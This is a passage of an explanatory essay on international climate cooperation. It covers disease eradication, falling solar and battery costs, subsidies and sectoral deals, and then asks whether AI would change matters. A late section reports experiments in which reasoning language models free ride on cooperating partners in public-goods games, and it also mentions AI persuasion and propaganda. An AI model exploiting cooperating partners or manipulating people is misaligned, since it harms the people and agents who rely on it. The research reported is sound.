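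Campaigners also needed to know where the virus was. Where nobody was immune, each patient infected about five others, so vaccinating 80 per cent of people should have been enough to end smallpox. In crowded parts of India, it was not. When vaccine ran short in eastern Nigeria in 1966, the American doctor William Foege had health workers search for patients and vaccinate the people around them. The outbreak ended although vaccinators had reached fewer than half of the population. Health workers later used the same method in India, where they searched about 100 million homes. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

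This method, which epidemiologists call surveillance and containment, worked partly because the virus lived only in humans, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and one dose of vaccine protected people for years.

As long as any region had smallpox, every other country had to keep vaccinating. In 1972 a pilgrim returning from Iraq brought the virus to Yugoslavia, where there had been no cases for four decades. It infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government vaccinated about 18 million people.

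The smallpox eradication campaign cost about 300 million dollars between 1967 and 1979, of which the infected countries paid roughly 200 million and foreign donors 100 million. Eradication saved rich countries about 350 million dollars a year in vaccination and border checks, so they recovered the donors' share in under four months. Poorer countries gained about 1 billion dollars a year. The United States had been spending around 150 million a year to keep the disease out, so it could have paid the entire foreign share alone and saved more than that within a year.

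Free riding was a minor problem because a single rich country had enough reason to pay for eradicating smallpox. However, American money was not enough, since teams had to search villages in places such as Bihar, and failure in one country would have undone the work in the rest. Governments that cared more about malaria had to let the teams in and support them. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine and worked alongside the United States during the Cold War. Even so, the WHO's budget for the campaign, about 2.4 million dollars a year, passed by only two votes.

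Polio has been much harder to eradicate. Vaccines have existed since 1955 and the worldwide campaign began in 1988, but the virus was still spreading in Pakistan and Afghanistan in 2025. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so health workers cannot find most carriers by looking for paralysis. Distrust has also hindered the campaign, especially after the CIA used a fake vaccination drive in Pakistan in 2011 while searching for Osama bin Laden.

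### Solar, wind and batteries

The costs of solar power, wind power and batteries have fallen as the world has built more of them. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, estimate that each doubling of total capacity reduces the cost of installing solar by about 34 per cent and onshore wind by about 25 per cent. At those rates, five doublings would reduce a cost of 100 to about 13 for solar and 24 for onshore wind.

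| | Cost in 2025 | Fall since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | $44 per MWh | 89% |
| Onshore wind power | $33 per MWh | 71% |
| Large four-hour batteries, installed | $140 per kWh of storage | about 95% |

More than 90 per cent of the large renewable plants that opened in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant could have in the same market.

Costs fall as capacity grows, but building more is not the only cause. Dardour and colleagues estimate that the cost of solar falls by 49 per cent with each doubling of capacity in Europe and by 15 per cent in Brazil. Europe's larger fall presumably came from buying foreign panels that had become cheap because of what factories elsewhere had learned, not from Europeans learning three times as fast as Brazilians. Panel prices also fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies built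 so many factories that they had to sell at close to cost.

Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2010 the IEA expected the world to have about 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2024. The world reached that figure in early 2015, and by 2024 it had more than ten times as much. It added 605 GW in 2025 alone, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Yet late in 2025, pv magazine reported, the IEA expected additions to average only 540 GW a year until 2035. The agency also predicted a drop in 2026, to just over 500 GW (TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). A drop is plausible because China has stopped guaranteeing a price for new solar power, but the agency's past underestimates are a reason to treat its forecasts with caution.

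Solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 30 per cent more than in 2024 and almost eleven times as much as in 2015, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Panels produce nothing at night, so their value depends increasingly on storage. In very sunny places, solar power with enough batteries to run around the clock costs 54 to 82 dollars per MWh. New coal power in China costs 70 to 85 dollars, and new gas power costs more than 100 dollars on average (pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026)).

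Costs do not fall every year. In 2026 the average price of battery packs rose by 5 per cent to 117 dollars per kWh, only the second rise since 2010, and the price of packs for grid storage rose by 23 per cent, according to a Chinese business report on BloombergNEF's annual survey (陆, 2026, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*). Demand for storage had outrun supply, and materials had become more expensive. Even so, packs cost 92 per cent less than in 2010 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*). BloombergNEF expected the world to install 45 per cent more storage in 2026 than the year before (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*).

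### Who paid for cheap solar power

Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but solar cells remained too expensive for ordinary use for another half century. In 2000 Germany guaranteed about 50 euro cents for every kWh of solar power fed into the grid, roughly ten times the market price, for 20 years. By 2010 Germans were installing more than 40 per cent of the world's new panels. Chinese factories, helped by cheap loans from state banks and land from local governments, grew by supplying German buyers. When European governments cut their support, China introduced a guaranteed price of its own. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied why panels became about 97 per cent cheaper between 1980 and 2012, and attributed around 60 per cent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market.

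The German policy's purchases lowered the price that everyone else paid later. An adviser who left this out could easily have called the policy a waste. It paid about 450 euros per MWh more than ordinary power cost, and each MWh avoided about 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so avoiding a tonne cost about 750 euros.

Suppose one unit of a clean technology exists, the next costs 160, and the dirty alternative costs 50. The cost of a clean unit falls by 34 per cent each time the number built doubles.

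| | Units bought | Cost of each at the start | Most that buyers pay above the dirty option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 | 160 | 110 |
| Second doubling | 2 | 106 | 112 |
| Third doubling | 4 | 70 | 80 |
| Afterwards | any number | 46 | nothing |

Buyers spend at most about 300 to make the clean option permanently cheaper than the dirty one. If the world then buys 1,000 more units and saves 4 on each, it gains 4,000. A country with 1 per cent of the world's demand gets only 40 of that, so a selfish government would not spend the 300. Making a technology cheap is therefore a collective action problem too. Germany has about 1 per cent of the world's people, but it paid far more than its share of the cost of making solar power cheap. Its government included the Green party, wanted a solar industry and had promised to phase out nuclear power, and this political will came before much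 of the knowledge.

Only a few countries needed the political will to make solar panels cheap, and only for a while. A parliament can abolish a carbon price in one vote, as Australia's did, but it cannot undo the world's knowledge of how to make cheap panels. In July 2025 the United States brought forward the end of its tax credits for wind and solar projects, yet renewables supplied 27.6 per cent of its electricity in the first nine months of 2026, up from 25.7 per cent a year earlier (Sustainability Online's *Renewables generated 27.6% of US electricity in year to date* (2026)). Emissions from its power plants were on course to fall that year despite record demand and federal efforts to prop up coal, according to Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use*. New projects could still qualify for the credits for a while, and some developers had probably hurried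 to do so, so the figures may overstate how well the technology competes without them.

### More clean power without less fossil fuel

Cheap clean power reduces emissions only if it replaces coal, oil or gas. Over the past decade wind and solar power grew fivefold, but coal use still grew by 6 per cent, oil use by 9 per cent and gas use by 21 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026). A new solar plant also has to compete with existing coal plants, whose owners need only cover fuel and running costs.

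In the power sector, however, growth in clean power has just caught up with growth in demand. Ember reports that the world used 849 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while clean sources produced 887 TWh more. Fossil fuel power fell by 0.2 per cent, and it fell in both China and India in the same year for the first time this century. Lempriere (2026) reports in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* that Ember attributes earlier falls to economic crises and other one-off events, but this one to a lasting shift. India's fall was, however, partly due to good rainfall for its dams and slow growth in demand.

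If fossil fuel power fell by 0.2 per cent a year, ending it would take 500 years. But from now on, each additional TWh of clean power displaces nearly a TWh of fossil power, unless it makes electricity so cheap that people use more. If clean sources added 1,400 TWh a year while demand grew as it did in 2025, fossil fuel power would fall by about 3 per cent a year.

Solar power costs $62 per MWh in the United States and $65 in Germany, compared with $36 in China. Dardour and colleagues attribute the gap to slow permits, long waits for grid connections and higher costs for everything except the panels.

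Distrust of a government also makes clean power more expensive, because a solar plant has no fuel costs and its owner pays for almost everything at the start. Financing a plant costs from about 3 per cent a year in the safest markets to more than 10 per cent in the riskiest. To pay for itself over 25 years, an average plant has to earn about 27 dollars per MWh at 3 per cent and 52 dollars at 10 per cent. Inflation, interest rates and the risk that a government will break its promises all contribute to the difference between markets. Long-term fixed-price contracts can cut the cost of power by 30 to 40 per cent, according to a study that Dardour and colleagues cite.

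Clean steel, cement and flying still cost more than the conventional versions. If a tonne of steel made without coal costs 150 dollars more and avoids two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the extra cost is 75 dollars per tonne avoided. That is more than twice what China or India would pay if acting only in its own interest.

### How much was technology and how much was policy

If the world's emissions had kept growing as fast after 2015 as before, they would have been about 5.4 billion tonnes higher in 2025. Wind and solar now generate about 4,400 TWh a year more than they did in 2015. Dardour and colleagues estimate that renewables of all kinds avoided 8.4 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025, which is roughly 0.78 tonnes per MWh. At that rate, the additional wind and solar power avoided 3.4 billion tonnes, nearly two thirds of the 5.4 billion.

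That estimate is probably too high. It assumes that without renewables, countries would have used just as much electricity and made it from coal and gas. Wind and solar power were already growing before 2015, so the older trend included some of their effect. Slower economic growth in China and more efficient cars and buildings also account for part of the difference.

The contribution of wind and solar cannot be divided neatly between technology and policy, since subsidies paid for much of the learning that made them cheap. In one IEA scenario, according to Solar Daily, American policy changes in 2025 leave the United States with 30 per cent less renewable capacity in 2035 than the agency had expected a year earlier, while renewables worldwide continue to grow rapidly. So a hostile government can slow the spread of a cheap technology considerably but is unlikely to stop it. Offshore wind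 is more vulnerable because it is still expensive. The IEA cut its forecast for offshore wind by about a quarter because of policy changes, supply problems and rising costs (IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*).

### Cooperating to move a market

Simon Sharpe, who worked on climate policy in the British government for about a decade, argues that diplomats have been wrong to spend thirty years negotiating over each country's total emissions, because this makes every tonne of cuts a burden that someone has to accept. Emissions per dollar of world output fell by about 1.5 per cent a year over two decades. Sharpe calculates that they needed to fall by about 8 per cent a year in the 2020s to keep warming to 1.5°C.

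Sharpe proposes that countries cooperate on one industry at a time, with the largest markets acting together in each. For cars, a few large markets could set the same date for ending sales of petrol models. Manufacturers would then invest in electric cars, which would become cheaper for everybody, including countries outside the agreement. In the example of the clean technology that costs 300 to make cheap, a group of countries with a tenth of the world's demand would get 400 of the 4,000 in savings, so it would gain even if no other country contributed. A climate treaty whose members share only the benefit of less warming has to be much larger before its members benefit as much.

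The aim is then to move a market past a tipping point, which is closer to a coordination problem than to sharing a burden. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett had similarly recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases and sectors, partly because he doubted that governments would accept strong trade penalties in a single treaty. At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, more than 40 countries endorsed a plan of this kind, the Breakthrough Agenda, which aims to make clean options the cheapest in power, road transport, steel and hydrogen.

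Industries differ in how well this works. A country that switches to electric cars gets quieter streets and uses less oil, but a steelmaker that switches to cleaner production alone gets only higher costs. Unless the major producers adopt a common standard or close their markets to dirtier steel, the first to switch will lose customers. China makes about half of the world's steel, so an agreement without it would achieve little. For steel, Sharpe's approach therefore still requires enforcement like that of the Montreal Protocol.

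There is some evidence that countries encourage each other to act. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) studied climate laws passed by 199 countries and the EU between 1990 and 2024. When other countries had passed twice as many laws in a given year, a country was about 19 percentage points more likely to pass one in the next. If emission cuts were only a burden, countries should instead do less when others do more. Melnick's explanation is that an ambitious law reveals that a government expects to profit from clean industry. In his model, learning from other countries' laws outweighs the temptation to free ride when governments are optimistic about the profits compared with the risk they see in investing.

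Melnick presents his results as correlations and does not claim that one country's laws cause another's. Governments may all have been responding to the same thing, such as cheaper solar panels. He also found that other countries passed more climate laws after Joe Biden won the US presidency in 2020, when a free rider would have done less. There was no clear change after Donald Trump won in 2016. But the 2020 comparison covers about four years on either side of the election, including the pandemic and the Glasgow conference, so Biden's victory may not have caused the increase.

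Countries that learn from each other still compete over who makes the new products. China has more than 90 per cent of the world's capacity to manufacture solar equipment, compared with about 2 per cent in the United States and 1 per cent in the EU. In 2024 the United States put a tariff of 100 per cent on Chinese electric cars, and the EU added duties of up to 35 per cent. These measures are meant to protect local factories, but they make clean cars more expensive for American and European drivers. Cheap technology has weakened one reason for countries not to act on the climate, but it has also led to trade disputes.

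## Whether far more machine intelligence would change the answer

Engineers needed about half a century to make solar panels cheap. Leaders of AI companies expect machines to do this kind of work much faster. If they are right, many more clean technologies could soon cost less than the polluting ones they replace, and countries would have less need to cooperate.

### What technology leaders expect

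In his 2024 blog essay *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI head Sam Altman predicted that AI far beyond human ability might arrive within a few thousand days. PC Gamer reported that he listed "fixing the climate" among future achievements, along with a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. A month later, an interviewer asked former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt whether the world could power AI and still meet its climate goals. According to ITPro, Schmidt replied that the world would miss them anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

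Schmidt's reason supports the claim that cooperation is the bottleneck, because he expects people to fail to organise themselves and hopes that inventions will make organising unnecessary. Elsayed-Ali (2025), writing for Project Syndicate, compared both predictions with the companies' own emissions, which had risen by 48 per cent since 2019 at Google and by 29 per cent since 2020 at Microsoft.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, said in September 2026 that the world would be using a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years. He still advised anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI", without choosing between solar, fusion and other sources. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) collects more specific hopes. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked about a perfect battery, the investor Reid Hoffman about fusion power, and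 the computer scientist Andrew Ng about better research on cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight.

These men all have money or careers in AI, and the evidence for such claims is often weak. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for environmental campaigners, Joshi (2026) checked prominent claims that AI benefits the climate. Only 26 per cent cited published academic research, and 36 per cent cited nothing. Most were about older, narrower programs rather than chatbots, and Joshi found no case of a chatbot cutting emissions by a substantial and verifiable amount.

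Past performance is a poor guide here, though. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, points out in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. It would be rash to assume that such systems cannot design a better battery. But whether a better battery removes the need for cooperation depends on who gains from using it.

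### Who would gain from the inventions

A battery that makes electric cars cheaper than petrol cars benefits the people who buy the electric ones, so it can spread without a treaty. This is the strongest argument for Altman and Schmidt's view, and solar power is a precedent.

Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air are different because their owner gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Suppose AI cut the cost of removal to 50 dollars a tonne, far below what it costs today. Removing the 320 billion tonnes that UNEP's path requires would then cost 16 trillion dollars. If each tonne does 200 dollars of damage to the world, that is an excellent bargain for the world as a whole. But even China and India, acting selfishly, would pay only about 35 dollars a tonne, and Sweden 26 cents. Jacobin also argues that removal is a public good on which nobody makes money.

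Reflecting sunlight has the opposite problem. Aircraft could spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere for perhaps a few billion dollars a year, so one large country could afford to cool the planet alone. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem, since the country that wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone else. Governments would have to agree on a temperature and on who may change it. Spraying would also leave the carbon dioxide in the air, and if the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within years.

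AI could therefore solve the free-riding problem for cars while leaving it in place for carbon removal. If countries cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight, AI could replace free riding with a dispute over who sets the temperature.

### What a country of geniuses could not hurry

Amodei gave a more careful version of the optimistic case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel prize winners in most fields and running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asked how much it would achieve. More intelligence may add little if something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Treating knowledge and cooperation as complements rests on the same idea.

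Amodei listed five such limits. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the climate.

| Limit | Amodei's example | On the climate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Power lines and steel plants take years to build |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the results to choose between theories | Nobody has watched a large ice sheet collapse |
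| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems stay unpredictable | Tipping points may be impossible to locate precisely |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears held back nuclear power | Permits, elections and treaties |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Capturing carbon dioxide from air takes a minimum of energy |

He expected that intelligence would make it possible to get around many of these limits over time. For instance, a malaria vaccine that people need only once would be much easier to distribute than a treatment they need for each infection. On climate change, he predicted that AI would make cutting emissions "far less costly and disruptive", which would answer many objections, though he added that a lack of technology isn't the only obstacle.

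He was less hopeful about politics. He saw "no strong reason to believe" that AI would favour democracy and peace as it would favour health, because in a conflict it can help both sides. He also noticed that people usually adopt new technologies when they can decide for themselves, while those that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. A driver can buy an electric car on her own, but she cannot build the power line that will charge it. In the later essay he compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

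Some optimists find Amodei too cautious. They ask how anyone can be sure an obstacle is insurmountable when machines could give it many times more thought than humanity has given to any problem. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't show that a way round the obstacle exists, and delay while looking for one does harm.

### The price of waiting

Dotson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, argues that climate policy suffers from a "lack of political will, not lack of information or lack of solutions". Dotson models energy systems for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. James Temple had made a similar argument in *MIT Technology Review* days after Altman's essay appeared. Dotson adds that every climate policy trades off cost, reliability, fairness and emissions, and that software cannot settle how much each should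 count. He fears that officials will use a model's answer as an excuse to dismiss public objections.

Dotson also compared two futures for the United States, one in which it starts cutting now and reaches zero emissions in 2050, and one in which it waits for a breakthrough. Waiting led to more than four times the emissions. That ratio depends heavily on the length of the wait. Suppose a country cuts its emissions in a straight line to zero over 24 years. Its total emissions equal 12 years at today's rate. If it instead waits ten years and then cuts in a straight line to zero by the same date, it emits 17 years' worth, about 40 per cent more. To match the first total after waiting ten years, it would have to cut to zero in four years. Even with far more intelligence, a country would find it hard to replace every power plant, furnace and car that quickly.

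A country can cut emissions now and develop AI at the same time, and the two conflict only where AI itself raises emissions. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes a model by John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk in which the electricity AI uses adds only about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. Economic growth has a larger effect. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25 per cent larger, the model's forecast of warming by 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. To cancel this increase, AI would have to make emissions per dollar of output a fifth lower than they would otherwise have been.

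That forecast starts from higher warming than UNEP's 2.8°C, and it would be too pessimistic if AI made clean energy very cheap. Sterman and Turliuk reply that new inventions cut emissions only after years of testing, financing and building, while the extra emissions come now. In their model, warming can still be held below 2°C even if AI speeds up growth, but this takes a substantial carbon price and support for renewables, which voters and parliaments would have to adopt.

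AI is also used to serve the goals of whoever pays for it, including oil companies. *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (Roberts, 2026) discusses a new estimate that AI tools which help these companies pump more oil, faster and more cheaply, raise the world's emissions by as much as 1.8 billion tonnes a year, or about 3 per cent of the total. This figure is the top of the range and comes from an economic model, not measurements. One of the two people presenting the estimate, Holly Alpine, quit Microsoft over its work for the oil industry.

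### Smart cars on two roads

Dror Poleg, who writes about technology and cities, uses traffic as an example of a problem that better drivers cannot solve. He argues that the jams would remain even if every car drove itself perfectly, as long as each one still looked for the fastest route for its own passenger.

An example adapted from the economist Arthur Pigou shows why. Suppose 100 cars must cross a city. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 0.6 minutes times the number of cars on it, so 6 minutes with ten cars and 60 with all 100. A perfectly informed driver takes the short road whenever it is no slower than the long one, so all 100 take it and everyone needs an hour.

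A traffic system that sent 50 cars down each road would cut the trip on the short road to 30 minutes and the average trip to 45. But the 50 drivers on the long road would gain nothing, and any one of them could save about 29 minutes by disobeying. If drivers took turns, everyone would average 45 minutes, provided they believed their turn on the short road would come. The best split takes one line of arithmetic to find, but getting people to accept it is hard, and Poleg concludes that "the scarce resource is consensus".

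Poleg thinks AI's real advantage in collective problems may be its ability to persuade, monitor and enforce on a scale no human institution has managed. An AI with those powers could end free riding, just as the collector does by taking 100 euros from each of the ten players. Whether people would want that, he writes, depends on who controls the system and what happens to those who refuse. This solution therefore needs more political trust than a carbon tax does.

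### Language models play the game

AI systems may soon act for people in negotiations and markets, so it matters whether they cooperate. Researchers have tested this by having language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play games like the one with the pot.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a game with three other players. Each player decided once whether to put its points in a pot that was doubled and split equally among all four, so a giver got back only half of its own contribution. The model gave in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to work through steps before deciding, it gave far less often with five or six steps, and in only 33 of 100 trials with fifteen. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered giving by 58 per cent.

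The next comparison was between ordinary models and versions that companies had built to reason at length before answering. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model contributed.

| Company | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

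In a game played once, keeping the points is the correct answer for a player who wants only points, so the result depends on the player's goal and does not show that reasoning itself makes machines selfish. In one trial, GPT-4o divided the decision into five steps, the last of which was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so the selfish goal was part of the procedure before the model reached an answer. Claude hardly changed when it reasoned for longer, and DeepSeek's ordinary model was already ungenerous. How a company trains a model seems to matter at least as much as how long the model reasons.

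The results of the repeated game are more worrying. Groups of four played ten rounds, told only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups cooperated about a fifth of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free riding on them, and GPT-4o gave less often as the rounds went on.

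Even a selfish player could have done better here. A player who keeps its stake while the other three give ends the round with 2.5 times that stake, instead of the twice it would have if all four gave. But it gets back only its own stake in every round after the others stop giving. Under the condition for repeated games, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least 0.5/1.5, or one in three. Four copies of one model are also closer than any group of people to Hofstadter's players who think alike, yet the copies of o1 did not act on that likeness. Able students in Proto and colleagues' experiments learned to cooperate in repeated games, but o1 did not.

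In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the players enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. At the start of each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. The pot grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it. Punishing cost the punisher one token and the victim three. Each player earned 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free rode.

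| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning, low effort) | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini (reasoning, high effort) | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The ordinary models enforced cooperation mainly with rewards, whereas people had punished more often than they rewarded. The results for o3-mini complicate the claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative, because the model contributed more when it reasoned harder. But it also earned less, ending up with fewer tokens than if everyone had kept theirs. Punishment probably explains much of this, since high-effort players punished more and each punishment destroys four tokens.

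All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since replaced them with far more capable ones. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how an AI would play today. They are better evidence that ability and cooperation are separate in machines too, so a developer who wants a cooperative AI has to train it to cooperate. If governments sent AI agents to climate talks, each would presumably train or instruct its agent to serve its own country, and the agents would have the same reasons to free ride as the governments.

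### A machine as mediator

AI might help more by working for all sides at once. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a test of an AI mediator in *Science*. Small groups of people in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted several statements of common ground, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the widest predicted support. Members criticised that statement, and the AI revised it.

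More than 5,700 people took part. They preferred the AI's statement to one written by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and rated it clearer and less biased. Their views also moved closer together. The advantage was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals.

The experiment measured whether people endorsed a paragraph, and nobody had to pay for anything or lost a job as a result. Climate diplomats are already good at writing paragraphs that everyone can sign, but the dispute in Antalya over the words "transition away" was about their effect on Saudi oil. An AI mediator might have found sooner that no wording would satisfy both the EU and Saudi Arabia, or identified a payment that would. It could also have consulted every delegation, including the developing countries that complained the organisers had stopped doing so.

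Amodei, too, hopes that AI will help citizens find common ground and navigate the services governments owe them. An assistant that told each Canadian family what it paid in carbon charges and what it got back would have made the rebate harder to overlook, but it would also have shown some families that they had lost money.

Conversations with AI can change people's beliefs about facts. In a 2024 study, Kaiping Chen and colleagues had about 3,300 people chat with GPT-3, an early language model, about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. The people who most doubted climate change liked the conversation least, but moved about 6 per cent toward accepting climate change. The same year, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a newer model lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent, and that the effect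 lasted at least two months. Such a lasting effect is unusual, and probably occurred because the AI could answer each person's own arguments.

People can believe that humans are warming the planet and still not vote for a carbon tax. Among French voters, the obstacles were doubts about the refund and about whether the tax would work. An AI could patiently explain the arithmetic to each of them, but it cannot guarantee what the next government will do. Opponents of a tax can also use AI, and Amodei lists better propaganda among its dangers.

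### Bluffing, checking and keeping promises

There is a proven limit to how well even a very clever AI could design deals that everyone accepts. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know privately what a thing is worth to them. They proved that if either might value it more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit both, unless an outsider adds money. Each side gains by bluffing, so some deals that would benefit both fail.

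Suppose a rich country would pay between 0 and 100 million dollars to have a coal plant abroad closed, and the plant's owner needs an amount in the same range to close it. Every amount is equally likely, and each side knows only its own figure. Under the best possible procedure, the plant closes only if the country's figure exceeds the owner's by at least 25 million. On average, the two sides lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains, and no amount of intelligence can recover that loss while the figures stay private.

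The problem gets much worse with more parties, and climate negotiations involve nearly 200 governments. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the chance of a group funding a worthwhile public good can fall toward zero as the group grows, if members can refuse to pay and each member alone knows what the good is worth to them.

AI could help by making private facts public. Climate TRACE, a coalition that Al Gore helped found, uses satellite images and machine learning to estimate the emissions of individual power plants, steelworks and oil fields, without relying on what governments report. Faster detection makes cheating less attractive. In the game with ten players, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.85 if the others notice a defection after five years, but only 0.67 if they notice after two. But satellite images cannot show how much a government would be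 willing to pay, or whether it will keep its promise after the next election.

A computer program can make a more credible commitment than a government's promise because others can read its code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself makes cooperation safe, even in a game played once, because it defects against any other program. Two countries could in principle let such programs set their carbon prices, but the commitment would last only as long as each country's parliament kept its program running.
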